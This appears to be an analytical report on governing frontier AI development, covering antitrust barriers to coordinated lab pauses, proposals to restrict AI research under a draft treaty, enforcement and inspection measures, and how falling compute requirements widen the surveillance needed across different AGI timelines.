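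The safest version of a laboratory limit would keep the newest models away from customers and capabilities researchers. It would need strong security, because a stolen model could quickly eliminate the laboratory's lead. Anthropic has moved some of its most sensitive work to restricted computing clusters for this reason. Mathur also reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests how much work a leading laboratory may need to do before it can protect a long lead.

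### Competition law

Companies that want to pause together face a legal obstacle in the United States, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, but they condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause would look like an agreement to limit output.

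Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer stop work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. Letting each company decide for itself carries little antitrust risk, but it doesn't commit any of them to pausing. A formal agreement would commit them, but it carries the greatest risk. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend but could still look like a coordinated restriction. The promises, notices and inspections that make a pause credible would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had an agreement.

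The same difficulty applies to loss limits. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could adopt individually, which is probably the safest approach legally. But a company that adopted a limit on its own could abandon it whenever a competitor moved ahead.

Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, including cases brought by state prosecutors and private claims for three times the damage suffered.

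Government guidance offers little help. The United States withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A 2014 statement allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of AI development or the timing of releases.

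Some lawyers think antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than it appears. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe can increase output and promote competition. Mondaq quotes a public argument by Jonathan Kanter, who once led the division, that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. OpenAI takes a similar position on its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks appear to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

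Officials also have good reasons to be suspicious of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption could protect themselves from competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made the same complaint. The European Commission once fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines but agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. AI companies could likewise turn a common safety standard into an agreement to do no more than the minimum.

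Congress could solve most of the problem by requiring developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of capability, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with one another. A narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and Chinese attempts to extract data. This would help them recognise a danger together, but would not clearly allow them to agree on a pause.

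### Investors and the belief in needing a lead

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever in such a sale, according to KTVU. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. As thezvi points out, it also stated there that the call to pace the frontier did not describe its own development or release schedule, so investors received no promise that it would slow down.

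Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day its six-week delay became news, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Investors may have considered six weeks too short to matter, particularly as the company continued to release products. They would find a year-long halt harder to accept, because Anthropic would still have to pay for chips and staff while competitors attracted its customers. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can consider its stated mission as well as profit, but it still needs money.

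Amodei defends staying at the frontier mainly on the grounds that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices. He admits that this strategy also speeds up the field, and that it works to some extent from second place. Shaya Zarkesh argues that the belief in needing a lead feeds the race. thezvi similarly argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it. Each company can consider itself more careful than its rivals and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead.

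This criticism is strongest when the rivals are companies that could all accept the same rule. If Anthropic and OpenAI each speed up because the other might win, binding limits on both would remove much of their reason to hurry. They would still fear Chinese developers, and Amodei cites the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first as a reason not to stop.

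## Whether research itself can be restricted

Limits on chips and laboratories weaken when somebody finds a better way to train models. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP to reach, and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24. A method that needs a tenth of the compute would bring that capability within the legal limit. Scher and colleagues therefore added restrictions on research to their draft treaty, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

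Gradual improvement would force regulators to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller clusters, until people could do dangerous training even on consumer computers. A single discovery could have a similar effect with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips from the start.

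### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across unmonitored sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. An international research division would class each activity as prohibited or controlled. Governments would have to stop prohibited research. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and let the division review it. The division could also change the categories, for example to add brain-inspired AI if that began to look promising.

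Research on particular applications would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft treaty mentions medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. In the medium-sized training runs it allows, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. Anyone who discovered a better method in secret would therefore struggle to use it on a large monitored cluster.

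The draft also forbids governments from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. This wording is meant to cover a company in one country that hires somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would set its own penalties. It would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries, since a chemist improving a drug-discovery model might find a method that improves every model.

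### Whether new methods need large experiments

Controls on chips would slow research without a separate ban if researchers could find better methods only by running large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that many discoveries had needed very little compute. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each original paper. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, and the draft treaty lets people keep twice that many unregistered. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2 (2019) would also have allowed about half.

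Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing to test, because they did the same calculation more efficiently. The transformer paper used one machine with eight older chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/250 of the threshold for monitoring proposed in the MIRI draft.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also left out reinforcement learning and the secret methods of closed laboratories. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might slow progress.

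Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a conclusion more favourable to compute controls. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from small models, measured how much extra compute the models needed, and found that the components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

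Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together provided a 1,309-fold gain, or 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

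Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so they extrapolated over an enormous range, and a small error in the fitted slopes would change the result considerably. The result also depends on the amount of compute used as the reference point. They calculated the 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a scale the MIRI draft would still permit under inspection. The draft's ban above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the gain from growing further but would not have prevented it.

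The transformer shows how both studies can be right, because it took little compute to invent but became much more valuable with scale. A compute cap might not stop someone from inventing its successor, but it would make the invention harder to recognise and less useful. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites reports from industry researchers that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this question as central to whether AI could rapidly improve itself. A commenter discussing Josephson's work on LessWrong argues that careful small experiments could in principle predict large gains, even when the small models barely improve.

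Laboratories use much of their compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a small share at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

High spending on compute does not prove that researchers need so much of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how easily extra research labour could replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. An elasticity above 1 means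 that the two replace each other fairly easily, while 0 means that extra staff are useless without more compute.

One version of Whitfill and Wu's model gave 2.58. Another, in which they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results have opposite implications for policy, and 27 observations are too few to show which is right. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent estimate for OpenAI.

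*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) suggests that most of the progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a ban on new algorithms would miss the main source of improvement. Restricting work on data would require inspectors to judge whether somebody had selected or written training text too well.

Compute caps would probably slow research that depends on scale, but given Barnett's evidence, they are unlikely to stop research altogether. To do that, a government would also have to monitor researchers.

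### How many people can advance the frontier

Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They started with the 2,708 contributors named in the announcements and technical papers for six models: 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 470 for GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They rounded this up to about 5,000 because Anthropic, xAI and some other companies do not publish comparable lists.

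Attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000, which gives a broader figure. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, gave a narrower one in 2025, when he said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. At the other extreme, millions or tens of millions of people know the basics of AI.

The count is rough because contributor lists include people who could not lead research and omit former researchers, as well as students who will soon be able to lead it. But even 70,000 is manageable. An inspector holding two interviews a day, 250 days a year, would complete 500. Ten inspectors could interview 5,000 people a year, and 140 could interview 70,000. Interviewing ten million in a year would take 20,000 inspectors.

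### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Scher examines 28 measures for enforcing a research ban. Some are meant to find secret projects, and others to monitor companies and chips that governments already know about. The table groups similar measures. Scher discusses privacy for only some of the measures, so most of the privacy ratings are judgements based on what inspectors would need to see.

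| Measures | What they could detect or prevent | Cost to privacy | Main strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, through people who know about them | Low | Among the most promising |
| Intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones | Hidden sites, chip rentals, unusual hiring | High | Among the most promising, but AI research leaves few physical traces |
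| Interviews; lie detection | False statements by researchers and officials | Moderate to high | Interviews are easy to start; polygraphs are unreliable |
| International search warrants | Code, notes and records of experiments | High for the people searched | Needs a warrant authority that rival countries trust |
| Sting operations | People willing to join or supply a secret project | Moderate | May miss a project that recruits only trusted staff |
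| Public orders from leaders to comply | Discourage participation in secret work | None | Detect nothing themselves |
| Automated code review | Forbidden methods in a company's code | Moderate, less if software reports only violations | Promising, if inspectors can show that it sees all the code |
| Resident auditors; records on request | Undeclared work at known companies | Moderate | Records are easier to obtain but weaker evidence |
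| Monitoring software; controlled workplaces | Forbidden work on company devices | High | Restrict staff who have done nothing wrong |
| Compliance statements signed by several employees | Discourage false declarations | Low | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Review of research plans; review before publication | Forbidden work that researchers submit | Moderate | Mainly prevent accidental violations |
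| Education for researchers | Prevents mistakes and encourages reports | Low | Cheap, but detects nothing itself |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in capability | Low | Can only prompt further investigation |
| Monitoring of chip design software and factories | Forbidden improvements in chips | Low for individuals | Useful only if the rules cover chip research |
| Review of training methods; review of training data | New methods or forbidden data on monitored chips | Moderate | Reviewing methods is promising; data checks need more research |
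| Monitoring of inference content | AI systems doing forbidden research | Very high, since it includes users' prompts | Users may disguise their requests |
| Analysis of chip activity | Forbidden experiments | Low to moderate | Legal and illegal work can look alike |
| Approved models only | Stops monitored chips from running AI researchers | Low | Present technical safeguards are weak |
| Limits on developing or spreading AI researchers; security for algorithms and data | Keep useful tools away from secret projects | Low to moderate | Company security would probably fail against a determined state |

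Scher ranks the measures informally by their benefits and drawbacks, without giving a level of confidence for each, and remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a useful model for encouraging whistleblowers. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI researcher who exposed a secret state project would probably need asylum for close relatives as well as money.

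He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, 50 to 500 of the original 5,000 would remain. Luan's estimate suggests that one government could gather enough of them for a serious project, though they would matter little if they were scattered and had few chips.

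Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, because monitoring known companies and chips reveals nothing about them. The draft treaty would allow surprise inspections of suspected sites, but only if its executive council agreed unanimously. The United States and China would both sit on that council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

### When AI systems do the research

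Counting and interviewing researchers helps only while people do most of the research. An AI system that can do research can be copied onto any suitable chips, and its copies have no colleagues or relatives who might report them. Inspectors would then have to find every cluster able to run such a system. However, Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

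The laboratories' figures suggest that this change has begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks requiring a few days of a skilled researcher's time. People still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

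Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is enough to keep progress accelerating when the supply of researchers and compute stops growing. In their model, that happens if

(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

Each part is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Using Epoch's capability index, they calculate that the product of the parts passes 1 if each extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which puts the product at about 0.6. They think the effect has been growing.

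Below this threshold, freezing the number of chips and researchers would gradually slow algorithmic progress. Above it, progress would accelerate despite the freeze, at least until it hit another bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. A government would then have to control what existing chips were used for as well as cap their number.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence research much through inference alone. The laboratories' newer figures make that less safe to assume. Scher suggests that a treaty could stop future systems from learning to do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of their training data. But testers cannot establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and a cap on code would not affect capable models that people had already downloaded or stolen.

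### Nuclear secrets and cryptography

The United States has tried to restrict dangerous knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person works privately and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act backed this rule with fines and prison sentences.

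The secrecy did not last long against a determined state. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, passed design information to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within about three years. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

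A country that knew how to design a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium to build one, and producing either required large, expensive plants. Secrecy and control of materials therefore reinforced each other.

Cryptography was hard to restrict because it required no scarce material like uranium, and anybody with an ordinary computer could use the methods. The US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, and placed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patent applications over the decades. But in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. Investigators spent years considering whether to charge him, then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover books, so supporters printed the source code as one, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

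Businesses wanted strong encryption for online payments, and foreign companies could supply it if American ones could not. The government relaxed its export controls as the court case over Bernstein's software progressed. Before that, the controls had led American companies to sell deliberately weakened encryption abroad for much of the 1990s.

New AI methods would probably spread as easily as encryption software. Large-scale training would spread less easily because, like bomb-making, it needs scarce equipment. Keeping methods secret could therefore add some delay while chips remained under control, but it would help less as methods became more efficient. The nuclear comparison is limited because American officials kept bomb designs secret while their own laboratories continued to improve them, whereas a halt to AGI research would require governments to give up the research themselves.

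### Research that is hard to classify

Some of the hardest cases involve safety research. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it follow instructions more reliably, but also makes it much more useful. A regulator could allow such work only on existing models at monitored sites. That would preserve a good deal of safety research, although the results might not apply to the more capable systems that people fear.

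Efficiency research is even harder to separate by purpose. FlashAttention, one of the innovations on Barnett's list, rearranges a standard calculation so that chips spend less time moving data, without changing the result. This makes existing models cheaper to run, which the MIRI draft would allow, but it also makes new ones cheaper to train. Barnett estimates that developing it took hardware equivalent to fewer than three H100s, so inspectors would be unlikely to notice similar work.

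A ban on better AI chips would be easier to enforce, because a few companies supply the design software and run the most advanced factories. Scher and colleagues want such a ban partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre harder to detect. They think inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. But some graphics chips for computer games contain similar circuits. If regulators exempted those chips, designers could keep improving hardware that also trains AI, and if they included them, the ban would affect a large consumer industry.

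The research division would have to decide such cases before anyone knew the results. US officials faced the same problem with gain-of-function research, but it would arise more often in AI, where a small change to software can be an experiment.

### Free speech and academic freedom

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching AI methods would face the same First Amendment objections as a licence requirement for publishing software. A treaty would not remove this obstacle, since American courts do not allow treaties to override constitutional rights. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding. Restricting funding is much safer legally, because the government can usually choose which research to pay for, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research.

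Governments could instead forbid certain experiments on large clusters and leave papers and lectures alone. Courts would probably accept this more readily than a ban on publishing, as they might a limit on training. But researchers could still publish untested ideas, and a secret project could then try them. How much this would help the project depends on whether new methods need large experiments, which is uncertain.

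Academics also object that open publication helps others find mistakes, including mistakes in safety research. Supporters of restriction can reply that universities already require approval for experiments on people and accept secrecy in some military work. But ethics boards mainly protect study participants. A board that prohibited a line of mathematics because of what people might later build with it would have much wider power.

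Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They propose narrow authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. This argument will not persuade researchers who doubt that superintelligence is near, and a research ban would depend on many of these researchers to report violations. An independent right of appeal and published reasons for each decision might win more of their trust, but a detailed explanation of why a method was too dangerous to publish could reveal the method.

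## How the scope of control depends on when AGI arrives

As long as someone keeps finding better ways to train models, the compute needed to build a dangerous system falls every year. More organisations can then afford to build one, and a government that wants to prevent this has to watch more of them. The number of people, firms, machines and countries a restriction must cover therefore depends on how fast the compute requirement falls and how long the restriction has to last.

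### The scope formula

Suppose that training a dangerous system with today's methods would take C₀ FLOP, and that better methods divide this requirement by *a* every year. After *t* years, the requirement is

C(t) = C₀ ÷ a^t

The time it takes to fall from C₀ to a lower level C₁ is

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln a

A regulator could take C₁ to be a legal limit, or the most computation that an unregistered cluster can do in a year. If *a* is 3, the requirement falls to a third of its starting level after one year and to 1/243 after five.

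Nobody knows C₀, because nobody has built the system. Researchers have tried to measure *a*, and *The Closing Window* reports estimates ranging from about 3 to 60.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is an example of how quickly access can spread. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), the computing for it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

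### Why estimates of the rate differ

The low estimate of 3 comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith used. (Halving every eight months means dividing by about 2.8 a year.) The study covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues placed models on a single capability scale and estimated how much the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year. Ho lists their main result as a sixfold reduction per year. When they compared individual models directly, their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold, but they considered this method less reliable.

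Aaron Scher of MIRI made a similar direct comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and trusted it more. For each level of capability, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. In the median result, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average based on his own weights gave about 60. Results for single levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, which is a good reason for caution. But in one of his checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

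A critic argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, had distorted Scher's result. The critic withdrew that objection after Scher removed both models and still got 16 and 44. Each then forecast how much less compute it would take a year later to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025. Scher's forecast was equivalent to a factor of 20 and the critic's to about 13, so they disagreed less than their argument suggested.

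Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a level somebody else has already reached, which they can do partly by distilling stronger models. If a ban had stopped anyone from training the dangerous system, a hidden project could not distil it and would probably progress more slowly than his figures suggest. His figures would become more realistic once somebody had trained the system and others could use it.

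Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people exaggerate algorithmic progress in LLMs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he says that, apart from the transformer and the correction of its settings, changes to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to engineering improvements that must eventually reach a limit.

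As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it for $73. He attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. That leaves a 100-fold saving over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model. Both models are also tiny, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some improvements matter much more at large scale.

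Ho's own best guess, for all stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He says the guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. Because the rate is so uncertain, a government would be unwise to design a restriction that works at only one rate.

### A worked example

The table applies the formula to two hypothetical systems, one that would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods and one that would take 10^28. The lower figure is pessimistic, because developers have already passed 10^26 without building AGI. The chip numbers assume the same speed and utilisation as the earlier calculations. The three figures in the last two columns are for *a* = 3, 6 and 60.

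| Requirement falls to | H100s needed to finish in a year | Who a government must watch | Years, starting from 10^26 | Years, starting from 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | A few large firms and states | 0 | 4.2, 2.6, 1.1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | Many AI companies and cloud providers | 2.1, 1.3, 0.6 | 6.3, 3.9, 1.7 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | All data centres | 4.2, 2.6, 1.1 | 8.4, 5.1, 2.2 |
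| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 16 | Universities and small firms | 5.7, 3.5, 1.5 | 9.8, 6.0, 2.6 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 | Private owners | 8.2, 5.0, 2.2 | 12.4, 7.6, 3.3 |

A hundredfold increase in C₀ adds about four years at the slowest rate but only 13 months at the fastest. The rate therefore matters at least as much as the size of the system, and a government can hope to change only the rate.

Cheaper chips shorten these periods for anyone with a fixed budget. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3 × *a* each year. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needed about $250 million of chips in 2025. That cost would fall to $500,000, the price of 16 H100s, after 4.6, 3.0 or 1.4 years, depending on *a*. A limit set in H100-equivalents would still apply at the same amount of computing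 power, but far more people could afford a cluster just below it.

### The burden of surveillance

Watching a few large firms is a normal task for a regulator. It involves sales records, site visits and audits, and affects hardly anyone else. Once 80 chips are enough to build AGI, the regulator needs every data centre to identify its customers and record what they do, and those records would reveal the customers' research plans.

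Monitoring clusters of 16 chips would be much harder, because the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 could in theory have filled about 940,000 of them. Most chips are in large data centres, but inspectors would have to make sure that the rest were not in a university basement or a small company's server room. They would also have to visit each suspected site repeatedly, since the owner could start a forbidden run the day after an inspection.

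If one chip were enough for AGI, the government would have to know what people did with computers at home. Byrnes noted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that Nvidia had sold about 130,000 of its best gaming cards, apparently mostly to individuals. He thought only extraordinary measures such as "totalitarian-level surveillance" could control a technology that ran on them. *The Closing Window* describes controls on compute as probably infeasible at that stage.

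A government could reduce the need for home searches by stopping sales of powerful chips to individuals and letting them rent computing power instead. That would protect privacy at home but not online, because the cloud company could see how customers used its chips. It also wouldn't affect chips that people already owned.

### Fixed dangers and moving frontiers

The leading developers benefit from better methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these improvements. An "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect" lets everyone reach a higher level with the same resources. Large investors therefore tend to discover new abilities first, and others reach them later.

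A rule that covers only the most capable models at any time can keep applying to a handful of firms, because the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and most organisations stay well behind. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, concludes that cheaper training makes compute "somewhat less governable" each year, and that how much this weakens control depends largely on whether relative or absolute capability matters. A rule based on relative capability can suit someone who wants to slow the frontier, but not someone who wants to prevent any system above a fixed level of danger, because small organisations eventually reach that level.

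The delay before followers catch up with leaders can also be useful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests preparing society for capabilities that will spread anyway, and Pilz and colleagues want governments to develop defences during the delay. For criminal hacking or biological attacks, such defences could allow a much narrower restriction. They would help less if the first dangerous system could defeat them. A ban on frontier work would remove the performance effect, since leaders would stop advancing, but it would leave much of the access effect, so everyone else would slowly approach the point where the leaders had stopped.

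### Forecasts of AGI

AGI forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different systems in mind. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

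Forecasters have often moved their AGI dates earlier. According to Ho, Ajeya Cotra's well-known model originally had a median of about 2050, which may have been more than a decade too late because it assumed slower gains in efficiency. Ho puts Cotra's recent estimate somewhere in the 2030s. Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI, guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that it would take 5 to 25 years.

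A government that took all these forecasts seriously would have to prepare for AGI to arrive in as little as two years or in more than twenty. The laboratories report that AI already does some of their research, which makes the early dates harder to dismiss but doesn't rule out the late ones.

### Short and long timelines

If AGI is two or three years away, it will probably come from one of a few organisations with enormous data centres. A government would know whom to approach and might need to inspect only a few dozen sites, but it would have little time to act.

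Legislation can take more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement, as the European Union's AI Act did for general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without specific rules for these models, which legislators added during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission could enforce them with fines only from August 2026. Over those five years and four months, a requirement of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 3 × 10^23 even if *a* were only 3. A similar process that began at the end of 2026 would finish in 2032, close to the end of the range that Scher and colleagues cite for automated AI research.

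Inspection methods would not be ready much sooner, because secure chips were still years away in 2025. If AGI arrived soon, governments would therefore have to use what they already had, such as emergency powers, human inspectors at the largest sites, the ability to cut off electricity, and whatever measures the leading companies would accept voluntarily. They would have little chance to correct a badly designed rule.

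If AGI arrives later, stigma has longer to discourage recruits, and regulators have time to hire staff and learn from mistakes. Engineers could finish the monitoring equipment, and experts might come to agree about the danger, as they did about mirror bacteria. But chips would also spread to more owners and countries, and training methods would improve.

If AGI arrives late, that may simply be because it needs far more compute than anyone has now, so small firms might not be able to build it as soon as it becomes possible. Suppose the largest training runs start at 10^26 FLOP and grow fivefold a year, and *a* is 3. The system that would need 10^28 FLOP with today's methods would then come within reach of the largest runs after about 1.7 years, when it would need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. It would take another eight years for 16 chips to be enough, or less than two years if *a* were 60.

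The scope of control widens the longer a restriction must hold after the leaders could first have built the system. Ordinary inspection might be enough to enforce a three-year pause if progress was slow. On almost any published estimate, a thirty-year ban would eventually have to cover private owners, unless something slowed research. If *a* fell to 1.3, the rate Byrnes gives for the core algorithm, the compute requirement would take about 24 years to fall from 10^26 FLOP to what 16 chips can do in a year. Limits on compute might cause part of that slowdown, and restrictions on research might add to it. A government planning a long ban would therefore have to monitor either researchers or a growing number of machines.

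### If a new method needs very little compute

The formula has so far assumed gradual improvement, but Byrnes expects a sudden drop in the compute needed. He thinks that large language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually discover a much more efficient method, which he calls "brain-like AGI". He guesses that with this method a single consumer gaming card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.

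Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People learned to farm, do science and build rockets without evolving a new brain design for each task, so an efficient general learning method must exist. He estimates the computing this method needs from an earlier report by Carlsmith, which estimates that the brain's synapses carry 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second and that each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to process. Byrnes prefers the lower part of both ranges, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. He thinks even this is generous, because a program could use the brain's methods without simulating its cells, just as a laptop can multiply numbers without simulating a pocket calculator.

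If human learning takes 10^14 operations a second, twenty years of it would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in under four months, and MIRI's draft treaty would let a cluster of that size go unregistered. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for a government to know where all the large data centres are.

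Byrnes also thinks stigma could move talent towards the research he fears most. Public hostility to AI is mostly hostility to language models, so researchers looking for a replacement for language models can say that they dislike them too, and present their own work as safer. He thinks regulation of people who experiment with small models is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

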